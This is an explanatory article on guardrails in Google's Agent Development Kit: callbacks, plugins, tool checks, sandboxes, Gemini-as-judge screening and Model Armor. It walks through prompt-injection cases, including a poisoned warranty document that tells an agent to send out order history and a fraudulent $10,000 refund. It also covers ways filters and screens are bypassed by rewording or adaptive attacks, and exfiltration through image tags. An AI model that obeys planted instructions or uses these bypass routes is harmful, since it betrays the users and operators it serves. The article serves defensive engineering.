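# Guardrails in Google's Agent Development Kit: callbacks, tool checks and a Gemini model as screen

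## What does Google advise, and against which threats?

Agent Development Kit (ADK) is Google's open-source framework for building agents. An agent is a program in which a language model, such as Google's Gemini, chooses which steps to take and which tools to call. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that queries a database, searches the web or issues a refund. Huizenga and Yang (2025) introduced ADK in *Agent Development Kit* on April 9, 2025, at the Google Cloud NEXT conference. Google was already using it for agents in its own products. Google optimized ADK for Gemini, but developers can also run it with models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others.

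ADK began as a Python library, and Google now offers it for Python, TypeScript, Go, Java and Kotlin. Google released the current major version, 2.0, for Python on May 19, 2026, for Go on June 30 and for TypeScript on August 21, according to its *Welcome to ADK 2.0*. Google lists no 2.0 release for Java or Kotlin. Laforge announced version 1.0 for Java on March 30, 2026 (*Announcing ADK for Java 1.0.0*) and for Kotlin on September 9, 2026 (*Announcing ADK for Kotlin 1.0*).

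Some developers added their own code to the old version of ADK by overriding its internal methods. Version 2.0 skips those overrides without raising an error, so any safety check in them would stop running. Google tells developers to move such code into callbacks, which are functions that ADK runs at fixed points in the agent's work.

### How an agent runs

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, built a demonstration agent that handles customers' returns. It reads a request, writes a short Python script to work out the refund, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt. Google's *Runtime Event Loop* describes the cycle that an agent of this kind goes through:

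1. The customer sends a message. A component called the Runner adds it to the history of the conversation and starts the agent.
2. The agent sends the model a prompt, which combines the developer's instructions with the conversation so far.
3. The model answers with either text or a tool call. A tool call is only a request. It contains the name of a tool and the arguments to give it, such as an order number.
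4. ADK runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
5. The agent calls the model again, now with the result in the prompt. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply, which the Runner passes to the customer.

The model can only request an action on the database. Ordinary code carries out each tool call, so a developer can put a check between the request and the action. But attackers can also exploit this loop, because whatever a tool returns is added to the model's prompt.

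### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its own safety rules, such as a message that coaxes the support agent into writing abusive text. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attacker can type it directly into the chat. In Saboo and Dong's example, someone with a $149 order tries to talk the agent into refunding $10,000.

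Indirect prompt injection arrives through material that the agent reads. Suppose a customer asks the support agent whether the warranty covers a cracked kettle. The agent opens the manufacturer's warranty document, which contains a planted instruction to send the customer's order history to an outside address. The customer's message is harmless, but the document enters the prompt as a tool result, and the model may follow the planted instruction as if the developer had written it.

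Current language models may obey a sentence planted in a warranty because of how they take their input. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains that the developer's instructions, the user's question and the document's text all reach the model in one prompt, and that the architecture does not rigorously separate them. Each turn of the loop gives planted text another chance to take effect. If the agent has a long-term memory, the text may also be stored there as a supposed fact and influence later, unrelated conversations.

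Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, the safety guide in ADK's documentation, lists these attacks as sources of risk alongside vague instructions and the model's own errors. Harm can therefore occur without an attacker. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email "Mike" about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. Google groups the harms into three kinds: pursuing the wrong goal, producing harmful or off-brand content, and taking unsafe actions such as making unauthorized purchases or leaking personal data. Some of Google's defences deal only with the second kind, harmful or off-brand content.

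Saboo and Dong advise developers to assume that an attacker can trick the model, and to enforce the important limits outside the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every request). They call prohibitions in the prompt, such as a line forbidding refunds above the order total, "soft constraints". An injection can override them, a later edit to the prompt can weaken them, and a new version of the model may treat them differently.

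### Google's five layers

Google arranges its advice in five layers: identity and authorization, guardrails, sandboxed code execution, evaluation and tracing, and network controls.

Identity comes first because a tool needs an account to access another system. One option is to let it log in as the agent, usually through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If an administrator gives that account read-only access to a database, the tool can't write to it, whatever the model produces. The drawback is that all users share the agent's level of access, so if the agent can look up every order, it can do so for anyone who asks, unless something else prevents it. The database will also attribute every action to the agent, so Google tells developers to keep their own logs of which user prompted each one.

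Alternatively, the tool can act as the person using the agent. That person signs in through OAuth, a standard way of giving a program limited access to an account, and the tool presents the resulting token. The external system then rejects any action the user could not have taken alone, which greatly reduces the risk of one customer using the agent to read another's orders. This protects the customer with the poisoned warranty much less, because the attacker wants that customer's own data and, as Díaz and colleagues point out, injected commands run with the user's authority. OAuth permissions also come in fixed bundles that are often broader than the agent's task requires.

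Sandboxing deals with code that the model writes. The refund agent generates a Python script for each return, and an attacker who controls that script could read passwords from the machine that runs it. Google advises developers who build their own sandbox to make it "hermetic", with no network connections, no calls to other services, and a full clean-up of data between runs so that one user's information cannot reach another user. Saboo and Dong run their agent's scripts this way, with no network, 64 megabytes of memory and a five-second time limit.

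The safety guide still recommends the Code Interpreter extension for Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI platform, as a ready-made sandbox, but Google has since deprecated it. Google's *Migrate from Vertex AI Extensions to Agent Platform* directs developers to the newer Agent Platform Code Execution Sandbox instead. According to Google's *Code Execution*, this sandbox blocks generated code from the host system's files and network, but it can keep its own state for up to 14 days, a period that the developer can change. A developer who reused one sandbox for several customers would therefore not get the clean-up between users that the safety guide asks for. Google's *Sandboxes overview* describes each sandbox as isolated from the others, so giving each customer a separate one should avoid the problem.

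Evaluation measures the quality and correctness of an agent's answers, and tracing records the steps it takes and the tools it chooses. Both help a developer see how the agent behaves, but neither stops a bad action as it happens.

The network layer relies mainly on VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature that draws a boundary around a set of cloud resources. Google says an agent's API calls (its requests to other software services) can then affect only resources inside the boundary. A hijacked agent could not, for example, copy the order database into the attacker's cloud storage.

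Data can still leave through the customer's browser. If an application displays the agent's reply as raw web code, the browser will run any code in it. Google warns that an indirect injection can get the model to include an image tag that makes the browser send the conversation to an outside site, or a link that does the same when the customer clicks it. The request comes from the customer's own computer, which is normally outside both the sandbox and the network boundary. To prevent this, the application should escape the model's output, an old web security practice that makes the browser show it as plain text.

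Google says that identity and perimeters, even when set up correctly, "only provide coarse controls around agent actions". For example, the request for the $10,000 refund comes from the right account, which has permission to record refunds, and goes to a database inside the boundary. Both layers allow it because neither checks the amount.

A guardrail is any check outside the main model that can block or change its input, output or tool calls. Google suggests building limits into the tools, checking calls with callbacks, or packaging callbacks as plugins that cover a whole application. It also suggests having a second, cheaper Gemini model screen input and output, or paying for Model Armor, a Google Cloud screening service. Gemini's built-in content filters are also guardrails.

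### What Gemini's own filters cover

The filters run separately from the model, so they stay on even if an attacker persuades the model to write something harmful. Some filters are fixed, and Google says these always block child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, an overview of the company's safety tools, lists copyrighted text in place of personal information.

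Developers can adjust the rest. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes four categories for Google Cloud: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, the filter scores how likely a response is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, and sorts each score into one of four levels from negligible to high. The developer picks the threshold for blocking. The strictest setting blocks a response if either score is low or above, and the most lenient blocks it only if either score is high.

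The configurable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model, so a developer who doesn't change the settings has only the fixed filters and the model's own training. Copying code from the safety guide may not help, because its Python sample explicitly turns the dangerous-content filter off, while the Go sample beside it sets the hate-speech filter to its strictest level. The filters come with Gemini, so an ADK agent that uses another company's model does not get them.

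Google says the adjustable filters on Google Cloud check only the model's responses, not prompts. For the separate Gemini API, Google's *Safety settings* describes a fifth category, for prompts designed to get around the filters. The service can reject such a prompt before the model answers. This filter is also off by default, and it blocks based on probability alone.

None of the categories describes an action. A tool call that refunds $10,000, for example, consists of a function name and a number, with no hate speech or sexually explicit content. Google says that filters and system instructions are robust for content safety, but that developers need additional checks against misalignment, unsafe actions and brand-safety risks. Elsewhere, it warns that system instructions have limits: "Motivated attackers may still succeed in jailbreaks and prompt injection." It gives the same warning about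 Gemini's default settings.

### Checks in code and checks by a model

Some of those additional checks are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code gives the same verdict every time for the same input and state. The others have a model read the text and judge it.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the deterministic kind with a spending rule. A "policy engine" intercepts an agent's purchase requests, blocks any above $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. A rule can also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, it can stop the agent from emailing outsiders just after reading data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. ADK supports the confirmation step directly. Laforge shows a banking agent in Kotlin that pauses before a transfer until the user approves it.

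Developers can test such rules in advance and audit them afterwards, and the rules limit the damage if the model goes wrong. But simple rules do not account for context, such as whether an email sent after reading a document is what the user wanted or theft. It is also hard to write rules for every action a versatile agent could take, and rules strict enough to be safe may leave the agent unable to do much.

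A judging model can take context into account and may recognize an attack in wording that no programmer anticipated. Díaz and colleagues think such models make attacks considerably harder and more expensive. But new attacks can get past them too, and the models' failures are difficult to predict, so Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own where an action is critical or irreversible. Google recommends combining the two.

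A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong. Saboo and Dong's refund agent has a gateway written entirely in code. One of its rules blocks messages that contain any of a short list of phrases typical of jailbreaks, so an attacker who words the message differently will get past it every time. Another rule limits the refund to the value of the order, and this limit does not depend on how the attacker phrases the request. But the demonstration code enforces it crudely, by searching the database command for the text "149.00". A production system would need to read the amount and compare it with the order.

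## How do callbacks, plugins and in-tool checks stop an action?

ADK pauses at several fixed points, called hooks, between a customer's request for a $10,000 refund and the database that would record it. At each hook, ADK runs any function the developer has attached. The function can allow the next step, change it, or replace it.

A developer can attach functions to one agent as callbacks, or to the whole application as a plugin, which bundles several callbacks. The table draws on Google's *Types of Callbacks* and *Plugins*, and lists the hooks roughly in the order a request reaches them.

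| Hook | When ADK runs it | Effect of returning a value |
|---|---|---|
| User message (plugins only) | As soon as the message arrives | Replaces the message |
| Before run (plugins only) | Before any agent starts | Ends the run, with the returned content as the result |
| Before agent | Just before an agent starts work | Skips the agent and uses the returned content as its answer |
| Before model | Before each call to the model | Skips the call and uses the returned response as the model's |
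| After model | When the model's response arrives | Replaces the response |
| Before tool | After the model requests a tool, before the tool runs | Skips the tool and uses the returned dictionary as its result |
| After tool | After the tool succeeds | Replaces the result that the model receives |
| Event (plugins only) | Before each piece of output goes to the user | Overrides that output |
| After agent | When the agent finishes | Adds content after the agent's output |
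| After run (plugins only) | When the whole run is over | None |

In Python, a function lets the step proceed by returning None, the language's value for "nothing". Any edits it made to the prompt or the tool's arguments still apply, so it can delete a card number from the arguments before letting the step proceed.

The user-message hook can only rewrite a message. To reject the $10,000 request at the start, a developer would use the before-run hook, which ends the run. Neither hook helps with the poisoned warranty document, because the customer's message is harmless and the planted instruction arrives later, in a tool result. A developer can first catch the instruction in the after-tool hook, and then in the before-model hook on the next pass through the loop.

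If a callback or plugin returns a dictionary before a tool call, the call is skipped but the agent keeps running. The model receives the dictionary, usually an error message, as if it were the tool's result, and may apologize to the customer or try again with different arguments. A cap on each refund would reject a repeated request for $10,000, but it would not stop a series of smaller refunds unless the check also added up what the customer had already received.

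An after-tool callback runs after the tool has acted, so a refund, for example, is already in the database. The callback can hide or edit the result before it reaches the model, but it can't undo the refund.

### Checks that fail without an error

An empty dictionary is an unreliable way to block a tool in Python. If an agent has a single before-tool callback and it returns an empty dictionary, ADK skips the tool. If the agent has a list of callbacks, ADK runs them in order until one returns a result, but it doesn't count an empty dictionary as a result. It moves on to the next callback, and if the last one returns None, the tool runs. A developer could therefore test a check on its own, see it block the tool, then add a logging callback after it and lose the protection. With plugins, ADK stops at the first one that returns anything except None, even an empty dictionary. Returning a dictionary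 with an error message blocks the tool in all of these cases.

Errors inside a check can also let an action through. Google's *Design Patterns and Best Practices for Callbacks* tells developers to catch errors in their callbacks so the process doesn't crash, and to decide whether the agent should halt or try to recover. Suppose a callback looks up an order's value before a refund and the database doesn't respond. If the code logs the error and returns None, the refund goes ahead unchecked. A safety check should return a refusal instead. If a plugin doesn't catch an error, ADK raises it as a RuntimeError in the developer's code, where it is at least visible.

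Some of Google's sample code checks less than a developer might expect. The sample before-model callback looks for the placeholder word "BLOCK" and skips the model call if it finds it. The Python, TypeScript and Java versions read only the first part of the last message, so they would miss the word in any later part. The Go version reads the text in every part of every message in the prompt. The prompt includes the conversation so far, so once a user has typed the word, the callback would block every later model call in that conversation.

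If a Python tool returns plain text, the after-tool callback receives a string, because ADK wraps the text in a dictionary only afterwards, and callback code that expects a dictionary will fail. Google's Java sample avoids this by passing on anything that isn't a map (Java's equivalent of a dictionary) without inspecting it, but a warranty document could easily arrive as plain text and so go unchecked.

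Google explains that the after-agent callback can only add to the agent's output, although comments in the sample code on the same page describe it as replacing that output. If the agent has written something abusive, the after-model callback can remove it, but the after-agent callback can only append something, such as an apology. ADK also doesn't run the after-agent callback if an earlier callback skipped the agent, so this callback is a poor place for a log that has to record every request.

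A plugin can prevent an agent's own checks from running. ADK runs plugins before the agent's callbacks, and if a plugin returns a value, ADK skips the remaining plugins and the agent's callback at that hook. Google lists caching (saving results for reuse) as a typical use for plugins. A caching plugin might save order details for all customers and return the saved copy when the model asks for the same order number again. If the agent has a before-tool callback to check that the order belongs to the customer, that callback would not run, and one customer could receive another's details. A caching plugin can also prevent a security plugin from running. ADK runs plugins in the order the developer lists them, so the security plugin should come before the cache.

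### Live sessions

ADK also supports live sessions, in which the user and the agent stream input and output to each other continuously, as in a voice call. Google's *Part 3*, a chapter of its guide to live agents, describes ADK delivering events in real time while the agent is still processing input. A user may therefore hear the start of a reply before any check can examine all of it.

In a live session, model callbacks run at different points of the turn than in an ordinary exchange of messages, and Google warns that blocking has different effects. It refers developers to separate guidance on guardrails for live agents. A check that works in a text chat needs to be tested again before a developer relies on it in a voice agent.

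In Go, model callbacks don't run in live sessions. If a Go developer offers the same agent by text and by live voice, a before-model check could work in the text version but never run in the voice version. A refund limit inside the tool would still apply to both, because it is checked whenever the tool runs.

### Limits inside the tool

A tool receives arguments, which the model writes, and tool context, which the developer can set. An attacker who has taken control of the model can choose the arguments but has no direct way to change the context, so Google recommends keeping the tool's limits in the context.

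One example is a tool that runs database queries. The developer writes a policy into the session state, which is data that ADK keeps for each conversation. The policy allows access to two tables and permits only SELECT statements, which read data. When the model submits a query, the tool checks that the query uses only the permitted tables, then that it begins with the word SELECT. If either check fails, the tool returns an error message to the model and doesn't run the query.

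If the tool identifies the tables correctly, no wording of the request will get the model access to, say, the payroll table. But Google's example identifies them with a hypothetical function, explainQuery, which the developer has to write. Searching the query for table names isn't enough, because a query can reach a table indirectly, for example through a view (a saved query that behaves like a table).

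The SELECT test guarantees much less, because it compares only the first six letters. Some databases accept several commands in one string, so a command that deletes data could follow a harmless SELECT. A SELECT can also call a stored function that changes data. The test also rejects some legitimate queries, such as those starting with WITH, which names an intermediate result. A read-only database account blocks writes however the query begins.

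Google calls this code conceptual, and its versions in different languages don't all do the same thing. The Java version applies the read-only rule backwards, testing for SELECT only when the developer has turned the rule off. The Go version skips the table check if the list of tables is missing or has an unexpected data type. If the list is missing in Python, the tool makes the safer mistake of rejecting every query that uses a table.

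The policy is also only as trustworthy as the code that writes to the session state. Callbacks can change that state, and Google suggests saving useful details from tool results there, such as a transaction number. If a callback mistakenly copied text from an outside document into the entry that holds the policy, the document's author could rewrite the limits.

### Checking a tool's arguments from outside

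When a developer can't change a tool, perhaps because another company wrote it, Google suggests a before-tool callback, which has access to the tool's name, its arguments and the session state. Google's example compares the user ID in the arguments with the one in the session. If customer 1001 has logged in and the model calls a tool to look up customer 1002's orders, the callback returns an error and ADK skips the tool. This works as long as the application stored the right ID at login and the tool uses the ID in its arguments.

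If both IDs are missing, the Python version of the check compares None with None, finds them equal and lets the call through, whereas the Go version blocks it. The Python version can also block too much. Once the session holds an ID, the callback rejects every tool that doesn't take a user ID, so the agent couldn't use a currency converter. A developer would need to specify which tools the check covers.

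More fundamentally, the Python code requires an argument called callback_context, which ADK doesn't pass to tool callbacks. The code as printed should therefore fail with an error the first time the model requests a tool.

Google says callbacks may not suit every tool, because the information needed to enforce a policy isn't always visible in the parameters. A refund request might contain only an order number and an amount, neither of which shows who placed the order or what it cost. The callback could look up the order, but Google advises against slow operations such as network calls in callbacks, since the agent has to wait for them. If the refund tool already reads the order, it's easier to put the check there.

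### Plugins for shared rules

An agent callback protects only the agent it is attached to. A shop might attach the user-ID check to its refund agent, later add an agent for exchanges, and forget to attach the check there. If the check is in a plugin, it covers both agents as long as the same Runner manages them. Google therefore recommends plugins for any security policy that isn't specific to one agent. Plugins also run before agent callbacks, so a callback can't skip them.

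Google's examples include two plugins that send text to a screening model or service. A third removes personal information from a tool's input before the tool uses it or sends it elsewhere.

ADK also comes with a plugin called Tool Call Integrity, which protects requests that the model has already made. When ADK stores a tool call in the session, the plugin uses a secret key to compute a signature from the call's contents. Before the tool runs, the plugin checks that the signature still matches the contents. Suppose an agent has requested a $149 refund and is waiting for a manager to approve it. If someone with access to the stored session changed the amount to $10,000, the signature would no longer match and the tool would not run.

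The signature proves only that nobody has altered the request. If an attacker persuades the model to ask for $10,000, the plugin will still sign that request. Google also says the plugin doesn't check tools that run as nodes, or steps, in a workflow.

### The refund demonstration

Saboo and Dong's refund agent, published in August 2026, has three defences outside the model: signatures on database changes, isolation for generated code, and the gateway of rules written in code.

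The signatures work much like those of the Tool Call Integrity plugin, but they protect the database. Each agent has its own key and signs every change it requests, and a guard in front of the database verifies the signature before writing the row. A background job can recheck the rows later and raise an alert if, for example, an intruder has changed a refund from $149 to $10,000 directly in the database. In the recommended production version, the private key never leaves a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the signing. The demonstration uses a shared secret in the code so that developers can run it on their own computers. In either version, if an attacker tricks an agent into recording $10,000, the agent's signature will still be valid.

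Saboo and Dong run generated code with gVisor, a layer of software that sits between a program and the host's operating system and handles the program's requests. Ordinary containers (isolated packages for running software) share the core of the host's operating system, so one flaw in that core can give an attacker control of the machine. With the network also switched off, a malicious script can't send out passwords, even if nobody recognizes it as malicious.

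The gateway's rules vary widely in strength. One rule blocks text that contains a 16-digit card number or certain markers of secret keys, but it would miss an American Express card, which has 15 digits. Another checks for six suspicious phrases. As printed, the filter would pass the attack that opens Saboo and Dong's article to the model, because none of the phrases appears in it word for word. One phrase differs from the attack's first sentence by a single word, and another is the sum of $10,000 written with two decimal places, which the attacker leaves out.

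The gateway limits the amount by searching the database command for "149.00", which might still stop the refund. But any command that contains that figure will pass, whatever amount it records. The search can also block correct refunds. The agent's job includes deducting restocking charges, so many customers with a $149 order should get back less than $149, and a command that mentions only the smaller amount would fail the check. Comparing the refund amount with the value of the order would allow those refunds and still stop the $10,000 one.

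Saboo and Dong advise developers to test the rules automatically whenever they change a prompt or switch models, and supply four tests. The refund fraud test passes because its message contains a listed phrase, so the gateway blocks it. The test would have failed if it had used the attack from the start of their article.

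## How does the Gemini screen work, and how well do such screens hold up?

ADK developers can use a plugin called Gemini as a Judge to add a second, cheaper Gemini model as a screen for attacks that a list of banned phrases would miss.

The plugin sends four kinds of text to Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast, low-cost version of Gemini: the user's message, the input to each tool, the output from each tool, and the agent's reply. According to Google, Flash-Lite checks the text for inappropriate content, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and labels it safe or unsafe. If the text is labeled unsafe, the agent gives a fixed answer: "Sorry I cannot help with that. Can I help you with something else?" This answer hides what triggered the screen from attackers, but also from customers who need to rephrase a harmless question that was blocked.

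The screen can catch the poisoned warranty at more than one point. It checks the document for planted instructions when the document comes back as a tool result. If the screen misses the instruction and the agent tries to send the order history to an outside address, the screen checks the input to the sending tool. It also checks the final reply, but by then the agent has already sent the data.

Google's safety plugins are part of its *Agent Development Kit (ADK) Samples*, a demonstration collection that is "not intended for use in a production environment". Developers should therefore expect to adapt and test the code.

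### Google's sample instruction

How the screen behaves depends on its instructions. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for screening and supplies a sample instruction with four kinds of unsafe input:

- attempts to jailbreak the agent by telling it to ignore, forget or repeat its instructions
- off-topic conversation, such as politics, religion, sports or homework
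- instructions to say something hateful, dangerous, sexual or toxic
- instructions to criticize the company's brands or discuss its competitors

The developer fills in the names of the brands and competitors and can add examples of safe inputs. The screen replies in JSON, a format that code can read easily, giving its decision first and its reasoning second. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation comes too late to affect the decision unless the model also reasons before answering. Asking for the reasoning first might work better.

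None of the examples resembles an instruction hidden in a tool result. The sentence planted in the warranty is an instruction to send some data to an address. It doesn't mention the agent's instructions, and it contains nothing offensive or critical of the brand. The $10,000 refund request could also get through, because refunds are on topic for a returns agent and the screen doesn't have the order's $149 value unless the developer supplies it.

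The sample instruction includes the rule "If you are unsure, say safe." There is a good case for this rule, because most messages to a shop are harmless, and most of the ambiguous ones probably are too. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, I've found the receipt" sounds a little like someone attempting a jailbreak, and blocking every such message would annoy many people to stop a few attacks.

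Because the rule lets doubtful inputs through, an attack only has to avoid being clearly flagged as unsafe. An injection that looks like ordinary business text and matches none of the examples may well pass. The rule also treats every check alike, even though wrongly blocking a question delays a customer by a few seconds, while wrongly approving a refund costs the shop money. A developer could keep the rule for chat messages but send doubtful refunds to a person for approval.

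The wording of the instruction can change the results a great deal. In one of Google DeepMind's tests of defences for Gemini, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Gemini was asked whether an email contained a prompt injection. Detection ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions of prompt injection. Detection also improved considerably when Gemini was given the whole prompt instead of only the email. Google's sample instruction doesn't describe prompt injection, and it gives the screen one input to judge.

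For content moderation, Google Cloud advises developers to test the instruction on their own harmless and unsafe examples and revise it until they get the results they want. It tells them to measure precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe items that the model flags. It also recommends setting the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, to zero, and turning off Gemini's built-in content filters, which could interfere with its judgement of harmful text. This advice would make sense for an agent's screen too.

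### Model Armor and streamed replies

Model Armor is Google Cloud's paid alternative. It screens for prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content, sensitive data and malware, and developers configure it with a template of settings instead of a written instruction. The template in Google's *Showcase of building a secure agent* sets the filter for injections and jailbreaks to "LOW_AND_ABOVE", so even a low-confidence match counts as a violation. This is the opposite of the Gemini screen's instruction, "If you are unsure, say safe", and should catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

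Developers can call Model Armor from an ADK plugin or apply it through Agent Gateway, a Google Cloud service that manages traffic between an agent, its users and outside systems. According to Google Cloud, the gateway lets several things through unscreened, including any prompt or response that contains a document such as a PDF. If the poisoned warranty arrived as a PDF, the developer would have to send it to Model Armor separately. The gateway screens tool calls and results sent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data, but it doesn't screen the list of available tools or the other resources that a server provides.

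Streaming makes screening harder. Many applications display a reply while the model is still generating it, and a sentence can look harmless until its last few words. Screening the whole reply before displaying it makes the user wait, but a screen that checks each fragment lacks the context to judge it.

In *Guidance on using Model Armor with streaming enabled*, a developer posting as marttinslucas reported that Google's sample Model Armor plugin judged fragments of a reply separately and blocked some of them, but later fragments still reached the user. One compromise is to hold back each paragraph until the screen has read it together with everything before it. This requires more screenings than checking the full reply once, but causes less delay. Agent Gateway supports streaming from ADK agents, but only through one method of calling them.

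### How small error rates add up

Suppose a customer's question leads the agent to make three tool calls. The plugin screens eight pieces of text: the question, three tool inputs, three tool outputs and the final reply. If the screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless text and its errors are independent, it would block 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, of harmless turns like this one. In practice the share would probably be lower, because a conversation that triggers one false alarm is more likely to trigger another, so the errors would fall on fewer turns.

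A false-positive rate of 1% is plausible for ordinary text. In the tests for *GuardrailAgent* (2026), four screens wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 2.2% of harmless items. The rate can be much higher for harmless tool outputs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), it ranged from 0% to over 90%, depending on the detector. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs in a set of agent tasks, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of the same outputs, enough to stop 3.1% of the tasks. The wrongly flagged outputs contained no instructions; a typical one was a password confirmation. A developer who tests a screen only on chat messages could easily miss this problem.

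False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and the screen catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It would block 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so fewer than one in eleven blocked messages would be an attack.

Even the assumption that a screen can combine 95% detection with a 1% false-positive rate may be generous. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared several detectors, including a language model acting as a judge. The judge was the best at ranking attacks above harmless text. But with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless items, the detectors caught only 0.9% to 12.5% of attacks. The test combined several very different datasets, so a screen tuned for one shop might do much better.

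### Are missed attacks "extremely rare"?

In its comparison of safety tools, Google lists a "Chance of extremely rare false negatives" as a drawback of using Gemini as a filter, but gives no figures. It lists harmful content, brand problems, model drift and hallucinations as risks the filter protects against, but not prompt injection, so the claim that false negatives are extremely rare may not apply to injections. Google does say the ADK plugin detects them.

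No one appears to have published a test of the plugin, or of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with Google's sample instruction. Researchers have tested other versions of Flash-Lite in similar roles, with mixed results.

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite achieved an F1 score of 0.844. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A judge would score 0.844 if, for example, it caught 84.4% of attacks and 84.4% of its alarms were correct. The best judge in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored 0.871 but took about 4 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.5 for Flash-Lite. Even at 1.5 seconds, the eight screenings in the earlier example would add 12 seconds if run one after another.

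Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse as a guard in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a study of attacks on an agent's conversation history. It flagged 103 of 220 attack turns that contained instructions (46.8%), 10 of 220 harmless turns that looked like instructions, and none of 220 ordinary turns. The guard flagged a turn only when its confidence was above 0.80, and a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks and caused more false alarms. On text shaped like instructions, checks written in code caught more attacks than the guard and caused fewer false alarms. The researchers did not measure whether the guard could catch attacks that those checks miss, which is the main reason to use a model.

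Open guard models, which anyone can download, provide another comparison. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, first measured how five of them performed without any attack on the guard:

| Guard | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% |
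| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% |

Guards that missed fewer harmful items flagged more harmless ones. The instruction "If you are unsure, say safe" would probably push a screen towards the bottom of this table.

These rates don't transfer directly to Gemini, which is a different model with different instructions. Kanwat's harmful items came from public collections of harmful text, not from poisoned tool results, and some of the harmless items were included because guards tend to flag them by mistake. The same guard's rates can also vary widely between tests. Shieldstral missed half of Kanwat's harmful items but only 13% on one of the test sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026). ShieldGemma missed far more than it wrongly flagged in Kanwat's test, but in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, the ShieldGemma models erred mostly by blocking safe content. Gemini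 could do better than any of these guards, but no published measurement supports Google's phrase "extremely rare".

### When attackers adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that nobody had adjusted to the screen. Shi and colleagues tested defences for Gemini 2.0 against both adjusted and unadjusted attacks. They used three automated methods to create attacks meant to make Gemini leak a user's passport number through a calendar tool. Without a defence, the best attack from each method succeeded at least 96.8% of the time. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the three methods for defences in which a model acts as judge.

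| Who judges, and what the judge reads | Success of unadapted attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself, reading the retrieved text and possibly its own response | 18.0–44.2% | 26.0–66.2% |
| A separate model, reading the retrieved text and the response | 0.4–68.2% | 5.0–14.8% |
| A separate model, reading the user's request and the response, but not the retrieved text | 0.2–0.4% | 0–3.0% |

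Surprisingly, two of the three attack methods did worse against the second defence after adapting to it. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence was still vulnerable but gave the attack software poor feedback. A real attacker can use whichever attack works, so the 68.2% is a better guide to the risk than the lower adaptive figures.

The third defence did best, and its judge never reads the text that the attacker planted. In the warranty case, the judge would see that the customer asked about a cracked kettle and that the agent is now trying to send the order history to an outside address. An ADK developer could build a similar check to run before each tool call. The Gemini as a Judge plugin, by contrast, also sends tool outputs to Flash-Lite, so an attacker could use planted text to try to manipulate the screen as well as the agent.

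This design has weaknesses too. If a user asks the agent to forward work emails and an injection changes only the destination, the judge may still classify the forwarding as plausible. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge blocks harmless tool calls. They tested only attacks that needed one extra tool call, and they warn that the classifiers may do worse against more complex attacks.

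In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, the larger Pro model detected 98.7% to 100% of attacks that hadn't been adapted to evade detection when it judged them itself, with a 2% false-positive rate. The cheaper Flash model detected 65.1% to 88.4% with no false positives. These models are now old, and Shi and colleagues found that results for one version of Gemini often didn't hold for the next. Developers should therefore repeat their tests whenever they change the screening model.

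Tests with old attacks can be misleading, as Google's work on Gemini 2.5 shows. After Google trained the model to resist injections, a set of older attacks succeeded only 18% of the time, down from 92% against Gemini 2.0. But when Shi and colleagues adapted their attacks to Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The paper did not test the Flash-Lite screen, so how well it would withstand the same attacks is unknown. The Model Armor result is hard to reconcile with Google's tutorial *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity*, which says the finished agent "CANNOT" be manipulated by prompt injection. Kanwat found that all five open guards were vulnerable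 to deliberate attacks as well.

Defenders of screens can reply that a screen is only one layer of defense. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, that a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own safety training. Nasr and colleagues, who assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, agree that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many attempts to talk a shop's agent into a refund will be of this kind, with people pasting in something they found online.

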